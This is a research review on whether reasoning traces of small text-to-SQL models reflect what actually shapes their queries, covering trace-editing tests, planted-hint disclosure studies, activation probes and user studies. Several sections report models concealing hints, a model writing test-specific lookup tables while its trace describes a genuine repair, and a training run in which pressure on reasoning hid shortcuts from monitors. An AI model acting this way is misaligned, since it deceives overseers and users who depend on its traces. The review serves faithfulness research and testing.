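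A model can have a low rate here without ignoring its trace. The smallest Qwen3 followed only 18% of edits, but it returned to the correct contents just 3% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, it failed to work out the result of the edit. Somov and colleagues' models had similar difficulty with edited queries.

Across all 25 models, the follows-edit rate and step accuracy correlated at 0.99. Some correlation is inevitable, since a model that can't track swaps can't carry a wrong arrangement forward either. Eight of the models were also versions of OLMo 2, most of them saved partway through training. None of these could do the task reliably, and their scores cluster at the low end of both measures.

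Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's steps before the edit were correct. On those, the smallest Qwen3 followed the edit 44% of the time, up from 18%. The rate still rose with size among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well. Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their steps even when the smaller ones get the steps right.

That conclusion is less certain than the main result. The check covers only the steps before the edit, and a model can get those right but still get later steps wrong. The 3-billion-parameter Llama followed 43% of edits by this measure, and more than half of all its edited runs ended without a valid answer. Having the model continue from the same point without an edit would show how much of the shortfall comes from failure to finish.

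### Why SQL may be different

The box puzzle is nearly impossible without written steps. When Xin asked for the answer directly, models that did well with written steps did no better than chance (1 in 24) on problems with four or more swaps. Many SQL questions are easier than the puzzle to answer directly. Su and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained on queries alone, answered 77% of Spider's test questions correctly.

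Recovering from an edit is also much easier in SQL than in the puzzle. A model can correct "the category is 'Bakery'" using only the word "grocery" from the question, whereas correcting an edited line in the puzzle requires redoing every swap from the start without writing any of it down.

Xin expects dependence on short traces to fall eventually as models learn to solve such problems without them. Results on Xin's easiest problems, which had only two swaps, hint at this. The direct accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 models on these problems rose from 0.09 at the smallest size to 0.58 at the largest.

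If this carries over, some parts of a query could depend on the written steps more than others. The model can copy the category and the year straight from the manager's question. It has more to work out if the manager asks which customers spent more than the average for their city, because the query must calculate each customer's spending and then each city's average. A written plan is more likely to matter there, though nobody appears to have tested this on a small SQL model.

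### Easy questions and hard ones

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* is a better guide to cases where the question contains most of what the model needs. It took traces that had led to right answers, changed one step, and counted how often the final answer became wrong. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles).

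| Questions | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: wrong after the edit | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% |

The edits did little damage where the model was good at the task and much more where it struggled. The kind of edit also differed between tasks, since the mathematics edits changed numbers and the others inserted false statements. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit, the researchers tried both kinds on easy and hard mathematics with Gemma, and difficulty mattered far more. False statements spoiled 6.5% of answers on GSM8K, the easy set, while changed numbers spoiled 64.5% on the hard set, multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

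Some of the figures are probably too high, because an answer can become wrong without using the edited detail, and some BIG-Bench Hard answers were right but marked wrong. When two people checked a random sample, the share for Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% to 24%. The benchmarks stayed in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

It was harder to tell whether a model had ignored an edit or corrected it. A language model made this judgement, and the share of still-correct answers it labelled as ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. SQL makes part of this easier because a program can check whether the query contains `'Bakery'`. Deciding whether the model openly corrected the error in its trace would still take some judgement.

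Edits a quarter of the way through the trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way through. Early edits leave more steps to build on the mistake. In a SQL trace, changing the choice of tables at the start could therefore have more effect than changing the count at the end, so a test that edits only the last step could understate how much the trace matters.

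These results seem to conflict with Xin's. Gemma was more accurate than Llama on all three sets of questions and followed the edits to its written steps less, while in the box puzzle the more capable models followed the edits more. The results differ because a model can recover from an edit more easily in mathematics. The question still contains the original numbers, so a capable model can recalculate, whereas in the puzzle the written steps are the only practical way to reach the answer.

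The manager's question is closer to the school mathematics. A capable SQL model might well ignore a false category or year in its trace. On such questions, the trace would reveal little about how the model wrote the query. The trace would matter more on questions near the limit of the model's ability. That would fit the gains Su and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B, which came mostly on Spider's harder questions.

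### Programs written after false reasoning

*RFEval* tested 12 reasoning models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on seven kinds of task, including code generation, which is closer to writing SQL than puzzles or mathematics are. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each problem. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue.

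To pass, a model's output had to be consistent from reasoning to answer both before and after the insertion, and the insertion had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. An output that departed from its earlier reasoning still counted as consistent if it identified what was wrong with that reasoning.

Models passed 50.27% of the tests overall but only 24.18% on code, the lowest of the seven tasks. The smaller models did about as badly on code as the rest:

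| Model | Code generation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.25% | 61.37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.48% | 58.46% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 21.20% | 46.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.15% | 41.95% |

Across the tasks, most failures came from outputs that became internally inconsistent after the insertion, so the 24% figure does not mean that code depended on the reasoning only that often. For example, a model might argue for the flawed approach and then write a working program without explaining the switch. The researchers suggest that such silent corrections are common in tasks with one right answer, because a model has to fix the mistake somewhere to complete the task.

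The code score is also coarse because it records only whether the program passes its public tests. Two programs that fail for different reasons therefore count as reaching the same conclusion. A SQL version could be more exact by checking whether the specific flaw in the argument appears in the query.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution when reading a SQL trace. If a model can abandon a flawed plan without writing down the change, a correct query may have come from reasoning that isn't in the trace.

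*RFEval* also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. MiMo-7B scored 60.05% across all tasks after fine-tuning on worked examples and 46.32% after subsequent reinforcement learning. Olmo-3-7B fell from 61.38% to 50.93%. Some small SQL models go through the same two stages. A similar drop is plausible for them because the usual reward doesn't depend on the trace's content, but none of these scores come from SQL tasks.

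### What fine-tuning does to dependence

Lobo and colleagues asked more directly whether fine-tuning weakens the link between a trace and its answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, common-sense reading questions or school mathematics. Only the mathematics examples included reasoning steps, so models fine-tuned on the other questions were trained to answer directly.

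They then cut each trace off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked the model for its answer. After training on the medical or common-sense questions, the Llama model was generally more likely than before to reach the same answer from a partial trace, so its answers had depended less on the missing steps. Replacing those steps with dots gave a similar result. The two GPT models barely changed, so the reported average decline comes mainly from Llama, the smallest model.

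Fine-tuning on answers alone may have made the answers depend less on the traces partly by making the traces worse. In one trace, for a question about an eye infection, the fine-tuned Llama repeated step after step that the patient had pain and blurry vision and that this was serious. Cutting such a trace short removes almost no information, so the answer could hardly depend on the missing steps.

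Xin seems to have found the opposite. When the earlier steps were right, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 followed edits at rates within 0.03 of each other in models with 4 billion parameters or more. The only large gap was at 1.7 billion parameters, where the post-trained model was also much better at the puzzle.

Both findings can be true because the training and the tasks were very different. Qwen3 was trained broadly to be a useful assistant, while the Llama model was trained to give short answers to one kind of question. A model can also learn to answer medical questions from the question alone, but even after post-training, Qwen3 could not track four or more swaps without writing them down, so it had to keep using its steps. Neither study fine-tuned a model on answers alone and then tested it on the box puzzle, which would show whether the training or the task caused the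 difference.

The content of the fine-tuning examples therefore matters for SQL. A model trained on queries alone and later asked to explain itself is in much the same position as the fine-tuned Llama. A model distilled from a teacher's traces is trained on examples in which the query always follows a trace, and there is some evidence that this makes the query depend more on the trace.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, followed the probability of a model's final answer as they revealed its trace one step at a time. If $a$ is the final answer and $r_1, \dots, r_i$ are the first $i$ steps, they measured

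$$c_i = P(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

A flat line means that the model already favoured its final answer before the trace began, and a rising line means that the steps made that answer more likely. For the manager's question, one could track the probability of `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` in the same way to see which step raised it.

The models tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters and answered common-sense, law-school admission and science questions. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces ended with a different answer from the one they favoured at the start in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the trace.

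This supports the idea that training on traces makes a model rely on them, but the distilled models may simply have become worse at answering without a trace, since their answers started out much less certain. The comparison also doesn't show which parts of the trace mattered, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues added steps without changing the content of any of them.

A model can depend on its trace as a whole and still give the same answer when one step is wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the distilled models in this experiment, was also the third model in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, where edits spoiled only 5.1% of its answers on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Those edits were made to the steps it wrote after its long thinking section, when it may already have worked out the answer. If a SQL model has a separate thinking section, a test needs to edit that section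 too, or it may miss the text the query depends on.

### Decoding the answer before the trace begins

Editing a trace shows only how changes to the text affect the model's output. Another approach examines the numbers inside the model, called activations, to see whether its answer is already fixed before it writes anything.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last token before the trace. For each model and task, they averaged the activations over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

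$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The direction $w$ acts as a probe, a simple detector that predicts "yes" if the activations on a new question point in a similar direction. The scores below give the chance that the probe rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
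|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |

The probe could nearly always predict whether a model would find an anachronism in a sentence. It did much worse on logical deduction, the task where writing a trace helped accuracy most overall. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 65.4% on those questions without a trace and 89.6% with one. The models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote the trace when the task required it, which fits the results on task difficulty.

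The traces could affect the answers even on the easier tasks. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's trace with one that supported the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions they tried, the same questions on which the probe was almost perfect. But replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. A model can therefore favour an answer before it starts writing and reach it without the trace, but still change it if the trace supports a different one.

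They also tried to change answers by adding multiples of $w$ to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible changed its answer, and its trace changed to support the new answer by calling the footballer a basketball player.

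The experiment doesn't show that the model was acting on a decision it had made before writing the trace. The researchers kept adding $w$ right up to the answer itself, so they may have pushed the final word directly. Strong pushes also made some outputs unreadable.

A query involves many choices, so a SQL version would need to test them one at a time. A probe might predict, before the trace, whether the query will use `DISTINCT`. The questions would need similar wording, because the manager's question contains the word "distinct" and a probe could succeed by detecting that word even if the model hadn't decided anything.

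### Small models that write SQL with no trace

*TinySQL* shows that very small models can write simple queries with no written steps. The researchers fine-tuned models with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on simple synthetic questions. For example, "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest" becomes `SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC`. The smallest model, which has two layers, got over 85% of queries exactly right on a version of the dataset that included sorting, counting and synonyms for the column names.

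The researchers changed names in the question or the schema to see which source a model used. When the question and schema used identical names, the smallest model took table names from the schema and column names from the question. This shortcut worked on those questions, so the researchers added synonyms to make the model match words by meaning.

They also used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. SQL keywords such as `SELECT` became likely in earlier layers, and table names only in later ones. The model seems to determine the form of the query before the names. This order describes processing inside the network, so we can't infer from it whether a written trace should discuss keywords before tables.

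To find the parts responsible, the researchers switched off most of the smallest model's attention heads, which move information between words. With 14 heads left on, the model kept 85.4% of its accuracy on the simplest questions. The method worked less well on the larger models, where the researchers had to keep whole layers to get comparable results. The parts that mattered also varied between similar questions.

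These experiments show that small models can produce a query from the question and schema without writing intermediate steps, at least for simple queries. A model that writes a trace could still produce its query without using the trace, or it could use the trace for only some parts of the query. *TinySQL* does not determine which of these happens.

Its name-swapping test could also be used on models that write traces. A tester could add the trace as a third source alongside the question and the schema, give each a different category or column name, and see which name appears in the query.

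## What moves the query without being mentioned

Editing a step shows whether the query depends on it, but not where the step came from. In the finance example near the start of the report, the query used the trace's odd definition of 2025, which came from a solved example that isn't mentioned in the trace.

An unmentioned influence can affect the query through the trace, as in the finance example, where the model writes a step that it would not otherwise have written and gives no source for it. An influence can also bypass the trace. Suppose a solved example in the prompt counts orders. The model plans to count distinct customers, but its query follows the example and counts orders. A careful reader could catch this mismatch between the trace and the query, but in the finance example the two agree, and the only clue is the odd definition.

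*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes a formal condition that detects only the bypass. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer. The trace is "complete" if

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information. In words, someone who knows the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. The finance trace could pass, because its dates already settle the filter, yet a reader still can't tell where the dates came from. To find an omitted source, a tester has to change the prompt.

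### Planting a hint

The usual method is the hint test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a suggestion planted in the prompt that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of the traces from the second run mention the suggestion.

If $a_n$ is the answer to question $n$ without the hint, $a'_n$ the answer with it, and $h_n$ the answer that the hint suggests, then the questions to keep are

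$$S = \{\,n : a'_n = h_n \ \text{and}\ a_n \neq h_n\,\}$$

and the disclosure rate is the share of $S$ in which the trace mentions the hint. Leaving out the other questions is fair, because a model that ignored a hint has no influence to disclose.

The approach goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They biased the prompts for BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, for instance by making the first option the right answer in every solved example. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, and their explanations did not mention it. Text-to-SQL prompts carry a similar risk, since many include solved examples whose accidental features the model might unexpectedly copy.

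Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two large reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic, where they did the work, reports that when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Readers would particularly want to know about hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the system. Claude mentioned these in 41% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 19%.

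Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

### Twelve open models, two of them small

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the broadest test so far and the most useful for small models. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, then answered them again with each of six kinds of hint. Five kinds added text to the prompt, and the sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options.

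The text hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint, and it found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases. A second procedure searched for phrases that suggest an acknowledgement, such as "professor" near "believes", and passed traces without a match to a panel of three other language models. This procedure found an acknowledgement in 82.6% of cases.

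| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without hints | Disclosure, Sonnet | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 67.7% | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 72.4% | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 73.3% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 79.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% |

The two small models did not mention the hint in about 40% of the answers that the hint had changed, according to Sonnet's grading. Neither model was fine-tuned for SQL.

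Model size does not seem to explain the differences in disclosure. Across the 12 models, the number of parameters used for each token accounted for only about 7% of the variation in disclosure ($R^2 = 0.07$), and the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table differ by nearly 25 points. With only 12 models from nine families, though, the comparison could miss a modest effect of size. A comparison within one family, between the two OLMo models, is also inconclusive because Sonnet rated the larger one higher and the other procedure rated the smaller one higher.

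The OLMo-3-7B-Think figure also warrants caution because Sonnet may not have read the full traces. Young's panel read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, to keep its prompts short, and Sonnet received the same prompt as the panel. This model's median trace had 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters. If the same limit applied, Sonnet read only about the first quarter of a typical trace and would have missed any later mention of the hint.

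The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claims | Disclosure, Sonnet | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

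The gap of more than 40 points for the professor hint probably arises because the two methods define disclosure differently. A phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to judge whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. A trace might mention the opinion but reach the same answer through scientific reasoning that doesn't use it. Its reader would know that the hint existed but conclude that it made no difference.

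Figures from different studies are even harder to compare. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Another small model, Qwen3-8B, did much better in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. When hints changed its answers to GPQA questions, it acknowledged them 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Four language models judged whether the hints were acknowledged. This is further evidence that a small model can disclose most of what influences it, and that one model's disclosure rate is a poor predictor of another's.

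### What the reader gets to see

Reasoning models often write a long thinking section and then a shorter final answer, and many applications show only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two parts separately for words connected with each hint, in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
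|---|---|
| Thinking section only | 55.4% |
| Both parts | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answers showed no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The words appeared only in the thinking section 58.9% of the time for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 32.2% of the time for Nemotron-Nano-9B.

The word lists include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model can use for unrelated reasons, and they miss paraphrases, so the 11.8% is not a reliable estimate of how often a model says nothing about the hint. But the difference between the two parts is too large for these flaws to explain, particularly since the listed words almost never appeared in the answer alone.

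A small SQL model's final answer is often just the query, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. If the application hides the thinking section, as it could with Sheng and Xu's models, the manager would probably not learn about the finance department's example, even if that section discussed it at length. A tester should therefore score the text users will see as well as the full trace.

### Without a planted hint

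Planted hints are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to the ordinary contents of a prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed influences without planting anything. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered "yes" both times, with a coherent argument for each answer.

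At most one of those answers can be right. Something other than the facts in the argument, such as a general leaning towards "yes", probably affected at least one of them. This method identifies the influence less precisely than a planted hint does, but it shows that undisclosed influences also occur with prompts that aren't designed to mislead.

The method also suits SQL. "Did more customers buy groceries than bakery products?" and "Did more customers buy bakery products than groceries?" should lead to the same two counts, compared in opposite directions. If one query counts customers and the other counts orders, the wording has affected what the model counted. A trace that presents the count as obvious in both cases omits the effect of the wording.

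### Whether the omission matters

One could object that failing to mention a hint is a trivial omission. People who solve a problem do not list everything that influenced them, and a SQL trace exists to work out a query, not to record its sources. The hint may also have decided a choice that was already close, in which case the trace could give real reasons and leave out only a small final influence.

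That is plausible for some cases, though the test cannot identify which ones. But the influence was strong enough to change the answer, and in these experiments the new answer was wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained models to follow wrong hints, the models often went beyond omission and constructed false arguments for the hinted answer in their traces. Such a trace is worse for the reader than no explanation, because the argument makes the wrong answer look independently justified.

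How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A query that correctly uses `p.category = 'Grocery'` is just as useful if the trace leaves out the solved example where the model found the spelling. If the example is wrong, however, the omission makes the error harder to find, so it can recur in every query that uses the same prompt. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a trace seldom mentions helpful material, readers can't easily tell how much a query depends on it.

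The objection is stronger against conclusions drawn from easy tasks. Anthropic notes that the questions in Chen and colleagues' tests were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning on harder ones. Writing a query with several levels of nesting may be hard enough. Chen and colleagues found less disclosure on harder questions, which suggests otherwise, but those questions were still multiple-choice, so a model could adopt a suggested letter without working anything out.

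### Training that rewards a shortcut

A model can also learn during training to use something in the prompt without mentioning it. In the lookup-table experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 received faulty programs to repair and some of the tests that the repaired programs had to pass. Its reward depended only on those tests. Its programs soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of a hidden set.

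In one task, the model received a program meant to find a small pattern in a larger grid, eight visible tests, and an instruction not to write a lookup table of the test inputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly noted unhandled inputs in its trace and proposed to slide the pattern across the grid and add error handling. The program it then wrote checked whether the input matched one of the eight tests and, if so, returned the stored answer. A programmer who read only the trace would have expected a normal repair.

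After ordinary training, the model almost never revealed the lookup table in its trace, according to both a search for lookup code and a language model that judged the wording. A 12-billion-parameter version behaved the same way. The SQL counterpart is a query that returns a memorised constant. Rai and colleagues found that a reward based on a single database can accept such a query.

Two further experiments in the same paper are closer to the hints a SQL model might receive. In one, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic problems that each included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model was rewarded for correct answers, so following the guess usually earned the reward. As training continued, it followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them in its traces. A SQL model trained by reinforcement learning with BIRD's supplied hints is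 in a similar position, because following those hints usually helps.

In the other experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when testing it. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reduce disclosure even when the training data contain no shortcuts, but it does not always do so. Anthropic reports that similar training on hard mathematics and coding problems at first increased how often Claude disclosed hints, before the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

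The results were much worse when the same company tested a deliberate shortcut. Training rewarded the wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time. But in most test settings, they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

### Training that puts pressure on the reasoning

In all these experiments, the reward did not depend on the trace. To estimate what happens when it does, Google analysed an existing small run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

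The model wrote about shortcuts less but apparently took more of them. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the 61% fall and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

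In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the fall. But this is a single pair of runs on a model unrelated to SQL. The usual reward for SQL models ignores the trace's content, so it doesn't create this pressure. A team that penalized suspicious-looking reasoning or rewarded clean-looking traces would introduce it.

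### A proposed hint test for SQL

No published study appears to have run the hint test on small fine-tuned SQL models, so the version below is a proposal. A text-to-SQL prompt offers at least three places to plant something:

| What to change | Version for the manager's question | A switch | A mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved example | An example about bakery customers whose query counts orders | The new query counts orders | "As in the example, count orders" |
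| The order of columns | In a shop that also stores `payment_date`, list it before `order_date` | The filter uses `payment_date` | "The first date column is the payment date" |
| BIRD's supplied hint | "Grocery products have the category 'Food'" | The filter looks for 'Food' | "According to the hint, use 'Food'" |

The solved example is probably the best of the three. The control prompt can contain the same example with a correct query, so the two prompts differ only in `order_id` and `customer_id`. Any switch is then due to the error rather than the presence of an example.

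BIRD's hints are easy to change at scale. The model is supposed to follow them, so changing its query when the hint changes is not a query-writing error. It counts against the trace only if the trace doesn't mention the hint.

Column order is the hardest to score, because it would rarely come up in a trace even if it affected the query. The nearest equivalent in Young's study, moving the wrong option to the top, changed very few answers. Young left it out of the disclosure rates because it adds no text that could be quoted in a trace. For SQL, too, changing the order is more useful for testing whether order has an effect than for measuring disclosure.

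A program should identify switches by parsing the query, because comparing results would have missed this switch on Rai and colleagues' grading database.

Scoring the mentions takes more judgement than in a multiple-choice test. If the query counts distinct orders, an accurate trace will include a phrase like "count the distinct orders", which reveals the content of the planted example but not its source. It makes sense to record whether the trace mentions the source, contains the planted content without the source, or contains neither.

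Suppose a tester plants wrong solved examples for 300 questions and the model switches on 60 of them (these numbers are invented):

| Trace | Number of switches |
|---|---|
| Says that it follows the example | 15 |
| Plans to count orders but gives no source | 35 |
| Plans to count customers | 10 |
| Total | 60 |

The disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 37% by the same Wilson formula as for the edit test. The denominator excludes the other 240 questions because they show no sign that the example changed the query.

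Of the cases in the other two rows, an attentive manager could question the 35 plans to count orders, though the trace would not show what caused them. In the remaining 10, the plan looks right but the query contradicts it, so the manager would need someone to compare the two.

The disclosure rate is also easy to misread without the number of switches. This model made 45 undisclosed switches in 300 questions. Another model that switched on only 6 questions and never mentioned the example would have a disclosure rate of 0% but would mislead readers far less often.

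The 240 questions without a switch are still a useful check. If 60 of those traces also include a statement about following the example, the statement appears 25% of the time whether or not the example made a difference. The phrase would be a habit picked up in training, and a reader could not use it to tell which queries the example had changed.

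## What a trace can be used for, and how to check it

A trace can help someone catch a bad query even if it fails an edit test or leaves out a hint, and a reader who skims a trace can be misled even if it passes both tests. Finding out what traces are useful for therefore requires watching people use them. The most similar studies used other kinds of explanation, or only the query, but their participants also had to decide whether a generated query had answered the question.

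### How people judge generated queries

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, recruited 97 undergraduates with no programming background. Each participant judged 30 answers from a text-to-SQL model, 17 of which were correct. Participants saw the question, the schema, a few sample rows and the result of the query, but not the SQL. They also saw one of three explanations. One group saw only a confidence score, which was the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its query. A second group also saw which words in the question had most influenced the query. The third group saw all of this plus a plain-English description of each step of the query.

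| Explanation | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Judged correctly overall | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 68.8% | 50.5% | 60.4% | 17 seconds |
| Score and influential words | 68.6% | 51.5% | 59.9% | 18 seconds |
| Score, words and steps | 72.8% | 54.7% | 60.9% | 36 seconds |

People who saw the steps took twice as long and approved more answers, both correct and incorrect, but judged them no more accurately. The difference in approvals was about four percentage points between groups of 30 to 35 people, which could be chance. The evidence is clearer that none of the explanations helped much, since participants judged 60% of answers correctly and approving everything would have been right 57% of the time. The figures also imply that about 64% of the answers they approved were correct.

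The step descriptions were accurate because a program had written them from the query. But an accurate description of a wrong query can still look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the right query would be. One participant said the AI was "often wrong but still convincing". A trace written by the model can also make a wrong query look reasonable, and it can differ from the query as well.

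Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, got better results with a similar explanation. Their system also describes the query step by step, but users can click on a step to see its result on the full database and rewrite a step to correct the query. Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid and two other systems. They got 85% of their completed tasks right with SQLucid, against 67% and 56% with the others, even though SQLucid's first query was right in only 48% of tasks. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with the text alone and 84.3% with clickable results and highlighting added. Being able to correct a doubtful query may matter more than these extras, since the undergraduates in the earlier study could only approve or reject an answer. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

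People who know SQL can read the query itself. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 analysts and graduate students 12 BIRD questions each. Half wrote their own SQL, and half used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o that wrote an editable query. The tool users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few people, that gap could be chance (p = 0.08). The gap shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose tool kept timing out.

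Participants talked as they worked, and 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse. Tool users got 57% of questions right when they had made a satisfied remark and 38% when they had not. For people writing their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the tool users' figures come from only four people, so the study might have been too small to detect a link between satisfaction and correct answers. Even so, 10 of the 23 questions with a satisfied remark were answered wrongly. Confusion seemed to be a better guide to whether an answer was right, because tool users got 31% right when they voiced it and 67% when they did not.

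### Four ways to be misled

The most obvious risk is approving a wrong query because its trace reads well. In *Reward-SQL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example from an 8-billion-parameter model they trained with rewards for correct results. The question asked for the five players with the highest average runs per match. The trace gave a sound plan, which was to add up each player's runs, divide by the number of matches they played, and sort. But the query joined a table it didn't need, an error that a reader could not have found from the plan alone. The join duplicated rows and inflated the run totals, while the match counts stayed correct because they used `DISTINCT`.

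A trace can also lead someone to fix the wrong problem. Suppose the shop also stores a `payment_date`, and the manager's count is wrong because the query filters on it. According to the trace, the query uses that column because a purchase is complete when the customer pays. An analyst who believes this adds a definition to the prompt, "bought means ordered", which corrects the count. But if the model chose `payment_date` because the schema lists it before `order_date`, the next question about orders in March may go wrong in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes a similar danger with a self-driving car. Its vision system mistakes a cyclist for a sign, its trace reports no obstacles ahead, and the engineers look for the wrong fault.

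Organisations may want to file traces as audit records. In the finance example, someone reviewing the grocery figure a year later would find "2025 means 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026" with no source. If the solved example has since been removed from the prompt, running the question again gives a different number, and the filed trace does not explain the change. A better record holds the trace together with the full prompt, the model version and its settings, the query, its result, and a copy of the data. An auditor could then repeat the run and remove parts of the prompt one at a time to see which ones affect the query.

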